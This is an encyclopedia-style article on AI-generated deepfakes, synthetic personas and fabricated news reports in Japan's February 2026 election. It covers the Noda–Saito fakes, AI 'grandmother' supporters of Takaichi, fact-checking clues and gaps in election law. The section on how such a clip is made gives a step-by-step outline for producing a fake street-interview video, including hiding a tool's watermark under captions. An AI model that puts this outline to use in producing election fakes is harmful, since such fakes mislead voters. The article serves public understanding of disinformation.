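# AI-generated fakes in Japan's February 2026 lower house election

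## The snap election and its online campaign

On 8 February 2026, Japanese voters elected all 465 members of the House of Representatives, the more powerful chamber of Japan's parliament. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had called the early election less than four months after taking office, and her Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) won more seats than any party had since the Second World War. During the campaign, AI-made videos about the election spread on YouTube, TikTok, X and other platforms. Some showed party leaders in scenes that never took place, while others showed elderly "voters" who do not exist or news reports that no broadcaster had aired. Voters faced "a flood of AI-generated fake content", according to The Decoder's *Japan's lower house election becomes a testing ground for generative AI misinformation*. Both that description and the videos' effect on votes are open to dispute.

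### A sixteen-day election

News that Takaichi was considering an election broke late on 9 January, according to *ボーターズ* (*Voters*, 2026), the magazine of the Japanese voter-education foundation 明るい選挙推進協会. On 19 January she announced the dates and asked the people to decide "whether I should be prime minister", as quoted in Asia News Network's *Japanese Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi to dissolve Lower House* (2026). She dissolved the house on 23 January, and official campaigning opened on 27 January. The vote came 16 days after the dissolution, the shortest such gap since the war, as Jiji Press' *Japan's Lower House Dissolved for Feb. 8 Election* noted. The gap was 24 days in 2017, 17 in 2021 and 18 in 2024, according to AsiaNews (2026).

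The official campaign was even shorter. Lower house campaigns last 12 days and upper house campaigns 17, according to *選挙運動について*, Kariya City's guide to the campaign rules. Snow fell across much of the country, and 46.5 percent of those who voted did so early, compared with 37.5 percent in 2024. A correction on the last weekend therefore came too late for a large part of the electorate.

The campaign schedule left little time to check videos. Daisuke Furuta edits the Japan Fact-check Center (JFC), a non-profit newsroom founded in 2022 under the Safer Internet Association. He wrote in the magazine of 明るい選挙推進協会 that short videos are harder to check than text because someone has to transcribe a great many clips and pick out the doubtful ones before verifying them. Meanwhile, he wrote, platforms keep recommending similar clips to people who watched the first. Jiji Press' *False Info Perceived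 as True by Many Voters in Japan Election* reported that Morihiro Ogasawara of Toyo University, who surveyed voters after the election, thought false information had exceeded the capacity of television and other news media during the short campaign.

### The parties and the result

Takaichi led a coalition of the LDP and the Japan Innovation Party. Komeito, whose core supporters belong to the Buddhist organization Soka Gakkai, had left the government in October 2025 after 26 years as the LDP's partner. When Takaichi's plan for an election became known, Komeito allied with its old opponent, the Constitutional Democratic Party. The lower house members of both parties left to form the Centrist Reform Alliance (CRA), while the upper house members stayed in their original parties. Yoshihiko Noda, who had led the Constitutional Democrats, and Tetsuo Saito, who had led Komeito, became the CRA's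 co-leaders. The CRA was barely three weeks old on polling day, so voters had had little time to learn what the two men stood for together and had little knowledge to help them judge a false clip about them.

| Party | Seats at dissolution | Seats won |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democratic Party | 198 | 316 |
| Centrist Reform Alliance | 167 | 49 |
| Japan Innovation Party | 34 | 36 |
| Democratic Party for the People | 27 | 28 |
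| Sanseito | 2 | 15 |
| Team Mirai | 0 | 11 |
| Japanese Communist Party | 8 | 4 |
| Others and independents | 29 | 6 |

The ruling coalition held 352 seats, enough to override the upper house, according to *A Landslide for Takaichi’s LDP* (2026). Seat counts differ slightly between sources. AFP's *Japan election results confirm super-majority for Takaichi's party* (2026), which used ministry data, gave the LDP 315. Some tables give the CRA 172 seats before the election, the combined total its two parent parties won in 2024. The CRA's 49 seats were the fewest for a main opposition party in the postwar era, according to Bernama's *Japan Election Results In Smallest Main Opposition Party In Postwar Era* (2026).

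The voting system explains part of the CRA's collapse, so the scale of the defeat can't be attributed to hostile videos alone. Jiji Press' *Table of Seat Tallies in Japan Lower House Election (Final)* (2026) lists 249 of the 289 single-member districts for the LDP, which won them with about 49 percent of the district vote. In the proportional ballot, where people vote for a party, the LDP took 36.7 percent and the CRA 18.2 percent. Masamitsu Takahashi, a Jiji commentator who reviewed the election for 明るい選挙推進協会, pointed to a policy change as another cause. To accommodate Komeito, he argued, the Constitutional Democrats accepted security laws and nuclear restarts that many of their liberal supporters opposed, and those supporters left.

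In the same issue, the political scientist Masao Matsumoto published large surveys taken at three points in the campaign. On 28 and 29 January, when campaigning had hardly begun, 23 percent of respondents meant to vote for the LDP in their district and 12 percent for the CRA. By 3 to 5 February, the figures were 31 percent and 14 percent. The LDP therefore started with a lead of nearly two to one, and any effect of the campaign's videos came on top of that lead. The surveys cannot separate such an effect from other reasons people moved to the LDP in the final week.

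### Campaigning online

Japanese law kept election campaigns off the internet until 2013. *Internet Election Campaign and the Public Office Election Law* (Yuasa, 2014) describes how an amendment that year opened it to candidates and parties. Anyone else of voting age may now campaign on websites, blogs, social media and video platforms too, but only candidates and parties may send campaign email, according to Miyazaki Prefecture's *本改正後における選挙運動・政治活動の可否一覧*, a table of what the amended law permits. Voters may not forward such email, people under 18 may not campaign at all, and everyone must stop campaigning the day before the vote, according to Ibaraki Prefecture's public leaflet *選挙運動の規制について*. An article of the law, translated in International IDEA's *Do any other restrictions on online media advertisement (beyond limits) exist?*, also bans paid online advertisements that name a candidate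 or party for campaign purposes, but parties may pay for advertisements that link directly to their own campaign sites. Posting false information to stop a candidate from winning is an offense, and defamation law applies as well, according to The Nation's *2025 POLLS* (2025). The rules in early 2026 were somewhat lopsided, since an adult could generally upload fifty political clips in a day but could not legally forward a party's email. The Diet did not pass rules on labeling AI content until July 2026, after the election.

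The stricter parts of the 2013 rules came from their drafters' fear that false information would spread virally and damage candidates before a short campaign was over, according to East Idaho News' *Japanese Political Campaigns Go Digital*. That fear now looks well founded. Email seemed the danger then, but the audience has since moved to platforms where strangers' posts reach people without anyone forwarding them. JCA-NET, a civil-society network, cites figures of 73 million monthly users in Japan for YouTube and 68 million for X in *Views on the February 2026 House of Representatives Election and Social Media* (2026).

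In a Tokyo Metropolitan Election Commission survey after the 2024 lower house election, voters in their 20s to 40s said websites and social media had helped them most in choosing whom to vote for, and far more people than in 2021 said election videos had influenced them. The commission's survey after the June 2025 city assembly election also found a sharp rise in contact with posts by people who were neither candidates nor parties, the kind of post campaigns control least.

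Views of election videos rose in 2026, but a smaller share of voters reported using social media and video sites to choose a party. Financial News' *YouTube Shorts Shook Up Japan’s Election* (2026) summarized an Asahi Shimbun analysis, which found that users posted about 90,000 election-related videos on YouTube during the campaign. These drew some 2.8 billion views, ten times the figure for 2024 and about 27 for every registered voter. Jiji Press' *43 Pct Used Social Media, Video Sites for Voting Decisions* (2026) reported that 42.7 percent of exit poll respondents said they had used social media and video sites in choosing a party, 4.2 points fewer than in July 2025. Jiji guessed that the amount of material had made people more cautious. Both figures can be right, because one person can watch a video many times. One LDP advertisement on YouTube passed 150 million views in a country of 123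 million people, so its total must include many repeat plays.

In the same exit poll, the LDP did about equally well among voters who relied on social media (37.9 percent) and those who made little or no use of it (38.8 percent), but the CRA won 8.9 percent of the first group and 20.8 percent of the second. Hostile videos might explain the CRA's gap, but so might age. Older people use social media less, and in Matsumoto's final survey, 27 percent of those aged 70 and over meant to give the CRA their proportional vote, against 4 percent of people under 30.

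### What counts as a fake

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video from a written instruction or a sample. Several words for its output have different meanings, but people often use them interchangeably.

A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered video, image or sound that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not, such as a clip in which a prime minister appears to make an obscene confession on the news. A synthetic persona is an invented person, generated by AI and presented as real. The Decoder reported that a YouTube channel of AI-generated grandmothers ranting about politics collected nearly six million views during the 2026 campaign. The victim of a deepfake can publicly deny it, but a synthetic persona depicts no real person who could do so.

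AI slop is cheap AI-generated content produced in bulk, mostly to collect views. The term describes how and why content is made, so accurate content can also be slop. For example, a channel that posted thirty near-identical clips a day about whichever politician was in the news, all with a synthetic narrator, would be producing slop even when it got the facts right.

False information is the broadest of these terms. It covers any untrue or misleading claim, whether or not AI made it and whether or not the person who shared it knew it was false. One example from the 2026 campaign that doesn't require AI is the claim that closing the government's Children and Families Agency would free enough money to pay for tax cuts. Some writers divide false information by intent. Keio University (2025), for instance, uses "misinformation" for claims that merely turn out to be wrong and "disinformation"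 for claims that someone spreads to deceive. The intent behind an anonymous clip is usually unknowable, so "false information" is the safer term.

AI-made content need not be false. A party that has a synthetic voice read out its real manifesto deceives no one about its policies. *2026年2月衆議院選挙におけるSNS調査報告* (2026), a study of social media posts from the election by the security company GMO Brand Security and the AI firm NABLAS, also notes that the use of generative AI does not by itself amount to false information. Many of the false or misleading claims checked during the campaign did not appear to involve AI. Furuta counted 96 articles in which the JFC, newspapers and broadcasters checked such claims, and only 16 concerned material that looked AI-generated. Journalists choose what to check, so the count does not measure everything false that circulated, but it suggests that the campaign's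 falsehoods were not mainly a product of AI.

### The fakes of 2023 and 2025

Japan's best-known political deepfake before 2026 showed Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, appearing to make vulgar remarks to the camera. It carried the logo of the broadcaster Nippon Television and a "Breaking News" banner in lettering much like the network's own. The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Fake video triggers fears of AI spreading misinformation* reports that a 25-year-old man from Osaka Prefecture made the video in about an hour. He told the newspaper that he trained a voice tool on recordings of Kishida's press conferences and a party speech, spoke the lines himself and converted his voice into Kishida's. He then took footage from a news report on an online press conference, adjusted the mouth to fit the words and added the banner.

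The video had been on Niconico, a Japanese video site, since the summer of 2023 without much notice. In November a 30-second clip of it reached X and quickly passed 2.3 million views. The man told The Japan Times (2023) that it was a "little joke", and he told the Yomiuri that he had meant it as satire and that prime ministers draw attention quickly because everyone knows them. Nippon TV called the use of its logo unforgivable. Kazutoshi Sasahara, who studies AI-made fakes at what was then the Tokyo Institute of Technology, thought the imitation of a news program helped the clip spread. It is unclear how many people the clip fooled, since some of the comments under it already called it a malicious fake.

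By the upper house election of 20 July 2025, false video had become a routine campaign problem, though AI still played a small part. One clip made it look as if Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba, Takaichi's predecessor, had threatened a newscaster during a commercial break on Nippon TV. The clip was conventionally edited real footage, and the JFC judged the claim false. In another case, a Constitutional Democratic incumbent complained of a YouTube video in which an AI-generated voice resembling the candidate's said things the candidate had never said. The Nation reported both incidents. By Furuta's tally, only one fact-check in that election dealt with suspected AI material, compared with 16 in February 2026.

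Foreign interference caused more alarm. On 15 July Ichiro Yamamoto of the Japan Institute of Law and Information Systems, a think tank, alleged in a blog post that Russian bots were spreading anti-government propaganda. He attributed the popularity of Sanseito, a small far-right party, to them, The Japan Times reported that week. The next day X froze the five accounts he had named. Deputy Chief Cabinet Secretary Kazuhiko Aoki said the same day that Japan was a target of such operations, according to Asia News Network's *Japan’s ruling coalition eyes steps against election interference*.

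The public evidence for Russian involvement was suggestive at best. Ichihara (2025), in *Japan’s Upper House Election Reveals how Russian Influence Operations Infecting AI*, examined the responses to one of her X posts, which shared a newspaper article about Russian influence operations. She attributed about 32 percent of the negative replies and quote posts to 94 Russia-aligned accounts. Her test was whether several known pro-Russian bots or trolls followed an account, but users can't fully control who follows them. A post about Russian influence operations would also attract more of these accounts than most posts would. Ichihara doubts that a formal investigation would settle much, because intent is hard to prove and many people repeat propaganda unwittingly.

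In a later analysis, a company examined 170 accounts whose profile details and creation dates suggested they were bots and found that 77 of them had pushed particular claims heavily in July 2025, according to Asia News Network's *Certain claims spread rapidly on social media during Japan’s Upper House election*. This is fair evidence of automated amplification, but it doesn't show who ran the accounts or whether any voter changed sides because of them.

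## Faked videos of opposition leaders Noda and Saito

Two deepfake videos of the CRA's co-leaders, Yoshihiko Noda and Tetsuo Saito, circulated during the campaign. In one, they unveil a red party logo resembling the imagery of the Chinese Communist Party. In the other, they interrupt their own official campaign broadcast to push over the desk and dance with folding fans. The logo video could do much harm only if viewers at least half believed it, while the dance video could make the two men look foolish even to viewers who knew it was fake.

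Much of what a reader would want to know about the videos is missing from the public record, especially for the first.

| | Red logo | Dancing broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Online by about 7 February | Late January |
| Platform | Not established | X |
| Account | Not established | Not established |
| Views | Not established | More than 1.6 million |
| AI label | Not established | Not established |
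| Real source footage | Not established | The CRA's campaign broadcast |
| Generated or altered | The logo; possibly the whole scene | The overturned desk and the dance |
| Removal | Not established | Reported, but not reliably |

### The red logo

The Decoder, relaying a report in The Japan Times, described a video showing two party leaders beside "a communist-style red logo". The original report appears to be *In Japan, generative AI takes fake election news to new levels*, because Business & Human Rights Centre's summary of it and The Decoder's article share a survey figure and an emphasis on platforms that reward high view counts. The Centre's *Japan* (2026) dates the report to 7 February, the day before the vote, so the video was probably online by then, but it could have appeared at any time in the preceding weeks. The most serious gap is the missing view count, without which nobody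 can tell whether the video reached a few thousand people or several million. Press attention is a poor guide to its reach because journalists pick striking examples.

The scene was plausible because a new party has to present a name and a logo, and Noda and Saito had held a joint press conference after the CRA's inaugural convention on 22 January, as Kyodo reported. Real pictures of the two men together were easy to find, although it is unclear whether the video's maker used any. Many voters would have found a fake CRA logo much harder to spot than a fake LDP one, because official campaigning opened only five days after the convention and they would not yet have known the party's real logo well.

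The color also played on the histories of the two parties behind the CRA. In Japanese politics, "communist" can refer to the Japanese Communist Party, a legal opposition party, or to the party that rules China. The Constitutional Democrats had coordinated candidates with the Japanese Communist Party in the 2021 lower house election, and conservatives attacked them for it. Komeito had long cultivated ties with Beijing and helped prepare the way for Japan and China to normalize relations in 1972. Voters had reason to wonder what these two old opponents had in common, and the fake logo suggested a simple answer, that both sympathized with communism or with China.

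The CRA's policies conflicted with the video's message, since the Constitutional Democrats had made concessions to Komeito on security and nuclear power. The Japanese Communist Party stayed outside the alliance and competed with it for seats. A voter who knew this would probably have dismissed the video.

Accusing an opponent of serving China is an older tactic than generative AI. Moriyama (2025), in *An Analysis of Counter-Narratives to Disinformation in the 2018 Okinawa Gubernatorial Election*, studied widely circulated posts that distorted facts to portray the candidate Denny Tamaki as a Chinese agent. Tamaki won, so the accusation is not always decisive, though an Okinawan election is a weak guide to a national one. The posts about Tamaki asserted a connection with China, whereas the deepfaked logo video appears to show Noda and Saito announcing one themselves.

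### The dancing broadcast

Campaign broadcasts are short television and radio programs in which parties and candidates present their policies. The Public Offices Election Law requires stations to air them as recorded, according to Asia News Network's *Japan's outdated election system* (2025). The joke depends on these broadcasts being among the most official-looking things a party produces.

J-CAST News (2026) reported in *選挙での中傷動画根絶は出来るか、国会で与野党が法案成立で合意* that the fake dancing clip spread at the end of January and that X displayed it more than a million times in one day. The Star's *Japan election* later put the total at more than 1.6 million views. These figures include people who scrolled past after a second or two. By comparison, YouTube videos related to the CRA drew about 140 million views during the campaign, according to an Asahi Shimbun analysis summarized by Financial News. The two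 platforms count views differently, but the clip clearly reached a large audience for a single fake, while making up a small part of what people watched about the party.

The CRA recorded a real campaign broadcast with the two leaders, but the overturned desk and the dance are AI-generated. One common way to make such a clip is to give a video generator a still frame from real footage and a written instruction, and the software then generates the seconds that follow. That method would explain how a sober broadcast could turn into a dance without a change of scene, but the tool and method used here are unknown, as is whether the maker altered the sound.

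AI CERTs' *Japan’s AI Slop Battle Against Election Fake News* reports that an anonymous account posted the clip on 30 January and that it came down within 24 hours. The date fits J-CAST's account. The other details need better support, because AI CERTs sells professional certifications and its article carries a notice that some of the content may be AI-generated. The article also attributes the removal to "authorities" in one passage and to X in another. Neither version should be treated as established, and the difference matters because the first would involve the state ordering or carrying out the removal of political material during an election, while the second would be a company applying its own rules.

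### Ridicule, satire and deception

The logo video contains a factual claim that the CRA could refute by showing its real logo. The dance video is harder to answer because most viewers already knew that Noda and Saito did not dance during their broadcast, and a denial would probably lead more people to look for the clip. The damage, if there was any, came from showing the two party leaders as a comic double act while they were asking voters to take a hastily formed alliance seriously.

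Mockery of that kind can also make a fair point. Doubts about whether the two parties belonged together were reasonable, and the alliance did not last. Japan Today's *New 'democratic reform' party to be launched after opposition split* reports that 48 of the CRA's 49 lawmakers had left it by September 2026. In January, a newspaper cartoonist could have drawn Noda and Saito dancing with fans, and nobody would have called it false information. On this view, the AI clip is a cartoon made with newer tools, and viewers can tell from its absurdity that it isn't real. A rule strict enough to stop it would also stop much legitimate political humor. J-CAST raised a similar concern about freedom of expression when it discussed how far a law could restrict campaign videos.

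The usual reply is that a joke loses its context once people copy it. J-CAST reported that this happened to another video from the same week, in which elderly women praised Takaichi. The original carried a notice that it was AI-made, but by 3 February that version had disappeared and a copy without the notice was circulating. The person who makes a clip may intend no deception, but a stranger can remove the caption or repost the video to people who don't know the account it came from. GMO Brand Security and NABLAS also noted that people often spread AI-made content without malice.

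This argument is strong for the elderly women, who looked like ordinary people saying ordinary things. It is weaker for the dancing broadcast, because the best evidence of fakery is in the picture and remains however often the video is reposted. A shortened copy could still mislead people, since someone who saw only a still of the two men holding fans might take it for a real but ill-judged publicity stunt.

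Real campaign broadcasts can also be strange. An Asia News Network article about people misusing the free airtime to attract customers describes how a broadcast by Airi Uchino, a candidate for governor of Tokyo in 2024, spread on social media. Japanese viewers therefore have some reason to believe that an outlandish broadcast is genuine, but less reason when it shows Noda, a former prime minister. Most people who watched the whole dancing clip probably recognized it as a joke, but no survey of its viewers is available.

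The satire defense is much weaker for the logo video. Parties often unveil logos, and nothing in the reported scene is absurd enough to alert a viewer who doesn't already know the CRA's real one. The video's maker may have meant it as a joke about the party's politics. If so, the joke worked only for viewers who knew enough to recognize it, and the video misled the rest about the party's logo.

Election results can't show how much either kind of video matters. In *AI汚泥の氾濫は米中間選挙を動かしたのか。日本にも参考になる『判定』の問題* (2026), Furuta, the JFC's editor, looked at the American midterm elections of November 2026, when AI clips mocking and smearing candidates circulated in large numbers. In the week before the vote, a fake video in Maine appeared to show the Democratic Senate candidate threatening campaign staff, but the candidate still won by more than seven points. Furuta found no evidence that such clips had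 decided the elections, but he warned that wins and losses do not measure how far the clips reduced trust in candidates or in elections. The same caution applies to the CRA's defeat.

### The response and the gap in election law

It is unclear whether the CRA publicly responded to either video or asked a platform to remove it, or whether fact-checkers examined them. The JFC published 25 fact-checks and six explainers on the election, according to Furuta's presentation slides, but these may not have covered either video.

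The best-known legal comment on the dancing clip is that the Public Offices Election Law does not address altered online copies of campaign broadcasts. AI CERTs attributes this comment to Harumichi Yuasa, a professor at Meiji University, but gives no source, so the attribution remains unconfirmed. Yuasa works on this subject, but his column for the Institute of Digital Forensics, *ディープフェイクと選挙運動* ("Deepfakes and election campaigning"), appeared in January 2024, two years before the clip, and cannot confirm what he thought of it.

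Asia News Network describes two rules for campaign broadcasts. Stations must air them as recorded, and candidates must maintain their integrity in what they say. These rules apply to the people who make and air the original, but they do not obviously apply to someone else who downloads the broadcast, adds a dance and uploads the result to X.

That would not make every altered broadcast lawful, because the bans on defamation and on false information meant to defeat a candidate still applied. A faked broadcast in which Noda confessed to taking bribes would fit those bans fairly well. The dance would be harder to prosecute, because a prosecutor would have to identify a false fact in an apparent joke and show that the person who posted it meant to defeat a candidate. The logo is an intermediate case because it conveys something false, but about a party's emblem rather than directly about a candidate.

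According to a summary by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the law passed in July 2026 requires labels on AI-made campaign images from March 2027, unless the changes are minor or nobody is likely to mistake the result for real footage. The second exemption depends on whether an image looks filmed, so a lifelike dance video could need a label even if everyone understood the joke.

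## AI-generated elderly speakers, street interviews and news reports

Some of the campaign's AI-generated videos showed synthetic speakers instead of politicians. These speakers, elderly women in the best-known cases, talked about politics as if they were ordinary voters. Other fakes copied the look of a news report. Such videos can influence viewers without attributing false statements to any candidate.

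### The ranting grandmothers

The Decoder reported that the YouTube channel of AI-generated grandmothers drew nearly six million views. The channel's name, its targets, the number of its videos and whether YouTube took it down remain unclear.

It is also unclear whether the videos carried an AI label, so nobody can say how deceptive the channel was. A bad-tempered grandmother is a stock comic figure, and if the channel presented itself as AI comedy, most viewers probably took it that way. But if it passed its characters off as real pensioners, it misled people about who was speaking.

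The view count is hard to interpret too. Six million views would be a modest average of 30,000 per video if spread over 200 videos, but a large average of 600,000 if spread over ten. Some of the views may date from before the campaign. Even if they all came during it, they would be about 0.2 percent of the 2.8 billion views that Financial News reported for election videos on YouTube.

DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, examined 26 similar channels abroad that published political videos in English and Russian. Its report, *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026), describes near-identical videos on several channels, names that resembled those of news outlets, and matching posting schedules. Eight of the channels stopped posting at the same time and later resumed together. These patterns suggest that someone is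 coordinating channels that look independent. It is unknown whether the Japanese grandmother channels had sister channels.

An earlier Canadian case was closer in size. DFRLab's *AI-generated news channels spread election fraud and separatist narratives in Canada* (2025) described channels whose videos had passed five million views before removal. YouTube suspended most of the channels during the investigation. A 12-day campaign like Japan's leaves platforms even less time to act.

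### The elderly women who cheered for Takaichi

On 28 January, the day after official campaigning opened, a video appeared on X showing elderly women speaking one after another into an interviewer's microphone. One asked whether people had seen "Sanae-chan's" speech and said it had stirred her. Another said they must use their own strength to clear the road Sanae-chan wanted to walk. J-CAST, citing the Asahi Shimbun, reported that the video had 1.84 million views and more than 20,000 likes by 4 February.

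The script skillfully makes the prime minister seem like a local girl whom the neighborhood grandmothers have always known. It uses "-chan", an affectionate ending for the names of children and close friends, and the women's speech has features of the dialect of western Japan, where Takaichi grew up.

J-CAST did not say whether the view count was for the original, which carried an AI notice, or for the unlabeled copy that replaced it. The count dates from 4 February, after the original had disappeared, so it is most likely for the copy. If so, much of the audience never had the chance to read the notice.

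The JFC discussed the elderly supporters in an explainer that also covered the dancing CRA broadcast. The explainer's title, shown in Furuta's presentation slides, describes elderly people "fanatically" supporting Takaichi and a sharp increase in AI-made fake images and videos. Fact-checkers can come across more fakes even if such fakes remain a small share of all election posts.

OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Political Videos Spread During Japanese Election* (2026), an entry in the organization's database of AI incidents, describes fabricated videos and images of street interviews supporting an unnamed candidate and refers to millions of viewers. It may well describe the same material as the Asahi's report on the elderly women, who also appeared to be answering an interviewer. Both are dated 3 February. AI also wrote the entry's summary, so its wording isn't very reliable. There may have been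 many fake street interviews in the campaign, but this entry is poor evidence for them.

Japanese news programs regularly ask passers-by for their opinions and show several answers in a row. Viewers know that an editor chose those answers, but they still tend to treat them as a rough sample of what the public thinks, and fake interviews rely on that tendency.

### How such a clip is made

According to a television program that J-CAST summarized in November 2026, faking a real person takes one photograph and ten seconds of audio. An invented elderly woman can be made without either, and she is also easier to make convincing, because viewers know how Noda looks and sounds but have no original to compare her with.

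The method behind the Takaichi clip is unknown. With ordinary consumer tools, someone could make a similar one as follows:

1. The maker asks a chatbot for a few short lines in the voice of, say, an 80-year-old woman from Nara who admires the prime minister.
2. A speech tool reads the lines aloud in an elderly voice. Some video generators produce the speech along with the picture, which removes this step.
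3. The maker describes the scene to a video generator: a shopping street, an old woman in a cardigan, a microphone entering from the side. Alternatively, the maker generates a still portrait first and has the software animate it, with the lips following the recorded voice. The maker then repeats the process for each speaker.
4. In an editing app, the maker joins the pieces and adds large captions like those on Japanese television. The captions help people who watch with the sound off, and they can also hide a tool's visible watermark or a badly drawn shop sign. The maker then adds a title and uploads the clip.

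Street interviews suit this process. Many video tools generate only a few seconds at a time and don't reliably keep a face consistent between shots. A montage of interviews avoids this problem because each answer comes from a different person. A script praising one politician can also be reused for another by changing the name.

Asia Business Daily's *'Efficient Money-Making' Among Strangers... AI-Driven Anti-Chinese Content Spreads in Japan*, which drew on Asahi reporting from May 2026, described simpler videos that tell stories with AI-generated images and synthetic voices. The stories praise Japan or portray Chinese people badly, and many carry no indication of whether they are fact or fiction. Some videos got hundreds of thousands of views and earned advertising money for their makers.

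### Fabricated news reports

The Decoder reported that fabricated news was spreading during the campaign but gave no specific examples. Two cases the JFC checked, one from two months before the election and one from more than three months after, show how such fakes work.

In December 2025 a video on Facebook claimed that Kimi Onoda, the economic security minister, had frozen all Chinese funds in Japan. It gave figures of 64,000 accounts and 18,700 properties. The narrator cited the Asahi Shimbun for the claim that the Cabinet Office, the police, the Defense Ministry and the financial regulator were working together. The JFC found no such report, and Onoda called the story completely false and outside her area of responsibility. The video had more than 4,700 likes and 400 shares. Some commenters were delighted, and one wrote that they had been waiting for this kind of politician.

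The JFC's finding concerned the claim, and it is unclear whether AI made the video. A person could have recorded it without AI. The case also shows that a political fake can flatter its subject without attacking anyone. Like the elderly women's praise, the story made Takaichi's government look good, and people who enjoyed it had little reason to look up the supposed Asahi article.

In the later case, an X user posted an AI-generated image on 22 May 2026 that looked like a frame from a news program. It showed a foreign-looking man beside captions saying that the first shrine visit of the new year leads to discrimination and that people must never go. The user presented it as evidence of a Muslim "invasion" of Japan. The post passed 1.11 million views, and by 10 June it was no longer public. The JFC found a SynthID watermark, an invisible signal embedded in the image data, which showed that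 an OpenAI tool had generated the image.

This image combines an invented news program with an invented person, which leaves fact-checkers with fewer sources to check. In the Onoda case, the minister could deny the policy and the JFC could look for the Asahi article. The man in the shrine image had no name and apparently belonged to no organization that could disown him, but the hidden watermark established that the image was AI-generated.

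### The signs fact-checkers look for

The published accounts of the elderly women do not mention a telltale visual error. The JFC's checks from the months around the election show which clues its staff use, though most of the examples are not political.

| Clue | Example | What the JFC found |
|---|---|---|
| Garbled lettering | Burning warehouse of the shopping site Temu, November 2025, 11.23 million views | Part of the lettering read "TEHU", and the pattern on a sign had no clear form |
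| Impossible motion | Giant hail in India, May 2026, 3.97 million views | A roof collapsed before the ice hit it, and a block of ice vanished into a narrow gap beside a car |
| Hidden watermark | Shrine-visit news image, May 2026, 1.11 million views | SynthID identified an OpenAI tool |
| Missing source | Frozen Chinese funds, December 2025, more than 4,700 likes | No matching Asahi report existed, and the minister denied the story |

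Several of these clues are of little use for checking a video of someone talking, because nothing falls or collides in an interview and the maker can keep shop signs out of the frame. A checker can still look for lips that are out of sync with the sound, teeth or fingers that change shape, and a microphone that merges with a hand. These flaws are harder to see on a phone and become rarer as the tools improve.

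Software is of limited help in detecting fakes. The JFC checked the hail video with the detection tool Hive Moderation, which rated the footage as likely AI-made. The JFC also listed the video's physical errors so that readers could check them. General chatbots are less dependable. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Information and Cognitive Warfare Newsletter* (January 2026) cited research in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok often failed to recognize videos from OpenAI's generator Sora once the visible watermark had been removed.

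A mark that survives may not help either. The warehouse picture still carried the logo of the AI tool Grok, which some commenters pointed out, but others asked whether the fire was real. Professionals also make mistakes. In November 2025 the JFC noted that Kyodo News and the Asahi had withdrawn a photograph from outside their newsrooms, showing a raccoon dog with a sea turtle in its mouth, after learning that it had been altered with AI. Furuta concluded after the American midterms that judging whether AI was used in an image is difficult for institutional as well as technical reasons.

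The clearest published evidence for the Takaichi clip is therefore the notice on the original version. It is good evidence, but it depended on the maker being honest and on someone seeing the notice before that version disappeared.

### Why an invented citizen is hard to rebut

When the person in a fake interview is AI-generated, there is no real speaker to deny the quotation and no relative or neighbor to say the interview never happened. Politicians praised in the interview have little reason to complain, and opponents criticized in it can't produce an original recording.

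Her words may contain nothing to correct. According to Furuta's slides, the JFC checks factual claims but not opinions, out of respect for free speech. A woman who says that a speech moved her is describing a feeling, and many real women could truthfully have said the same about Takaichi's speeches. A fact-checker can establish that the speaker is AI-generated but can't rate her opinion true or false.

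AI-generated street interviews mislead viewers by implying that an interviewer found real supporters in public. Showing several in a row suggests that such support is common. Viewers may take that as a reason to join in, or at least to think that a candidate they had doubted must have something to offer.

Even this implied claim may be partly true. The LDP led the CRA by about two to one in Masao Matsumoto's polls, and it certainly had many elderly supporters. Pointing out that the women are fake removes one piece of evidence that women like them exist, but it doesn't show that they don't. A viewer who already believed Takaichi was popular can accept the correction without changing that belief.

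An invented speaker can also harm real people, as an American example shows. NextDraft's newsletter item *Breaking News* quotes a New York Times account of an AI-generated TikTok video in which a television reporter appeared to interview a woman about selling her food stamps for cash, which would be a crime. Hundreds of commenters condemned her, some in openly racist terms, and others attacked government assistance programs. The anger extended to aid recipients in general, even though the clip defamed no actual person. A fake video of a Japanese pensioner boasting of cheating the welfare office could have the same effect.

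Election law does not clearly cover these clips. The ban on false information meant to defeat a candidate does not obviously apply to praise. Article 235 of the Public Offices Election Law also forbids false statements about who supports a candidate when the aim is to get that candidate elected. A prosecutor might try to apply it to imaginary supporters, but the case would be much clearer if someone had falsely announced the backing of a real governor or trade union. A labeling duty like the one in the July 2026 law avoids the problem because it applies even when a clip has no victim and makes no false statement.

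Invented citizens are arguably less worrying than faked politicians. Advertisers have long hired actors to play satisfied customers, and campaigns choose which supporters stand behind the candidate. A false confession by a party leader could change what voters believe about that leader, while an AI-generated grandmother's praise mostly repeats what supporters already say. Because one unknown woman's opinion carries little authority, her influence would have to come from many clips or many copies.

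Viewers can also ask who recorded an interview, which does not depend on spotting visual errors. A broadcaster's street interview has a program, a date and a crew, and a newsroom can confirm that it aired. An anonymous clip with no traceable source may still be real, since ordinary people often film each other, but it is weak evidence of what the public thinks.

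## Who made the videos, and how platforms paid for views

The makers of the campaign's best-known AI videos remain anonymous. Nobody who made the red logo video, the dancing broadcast or the footage of elderly women praising Takaichi appears to have given a published interview, so their tools, working time and motives are unknown. But people who do similar work have told reporters about the money involved, which helps explain why such clips keep appearing.

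### Creators who have talked

The best-documented maker of a Japanese political deepfake is still the man who faked Kishida in 2023, and the motive he gave was humor.

By the upper house election of July 2025, many people were making political videos without AI by cutting footage posted by parties and candidates into short "highlight videos". Some wanted to help a party or candidate and others wanted advertising revenue, The Japan Times reported. One of them, a former company employee in his 30s living in Tokyo, had been posting such videos on YouTube since December 2023. Someone who already runs a channel like that has the editing skills and followers to make and spread AI clips, and a video generator gives them footage that no party has posted.

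Clients can pay for videos too. One disputed allegation concerns smear videos and Takaichi's own camp.

### The anti-Chinese video business

The fullest accounts of people making AI videos for money in Japan are about videos that tell invented stories of Chinese people behaving badly. The Asahi Shimbun investigated the business of making these videos in April and May 2026.

The May report, which Asia Business Daily summarized, featured a man in his twenties who had answered an online job advertisement two years earlier. He received finished scripts and used AI to generate pictures of the characters and scenes. Typing a phrase such as "Chinese person loudly protesting" produced a convincing image within minutes. He had a manual with instructions to use real place names even in fictional stories, and to make the audio easy to follow because most viewers were elderly. He said he had no ideology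 or grudge against foreigners and assumed viewers would recognize the stories as fiction. About six months later, he searched for the script titles and found his videos going online one after another.

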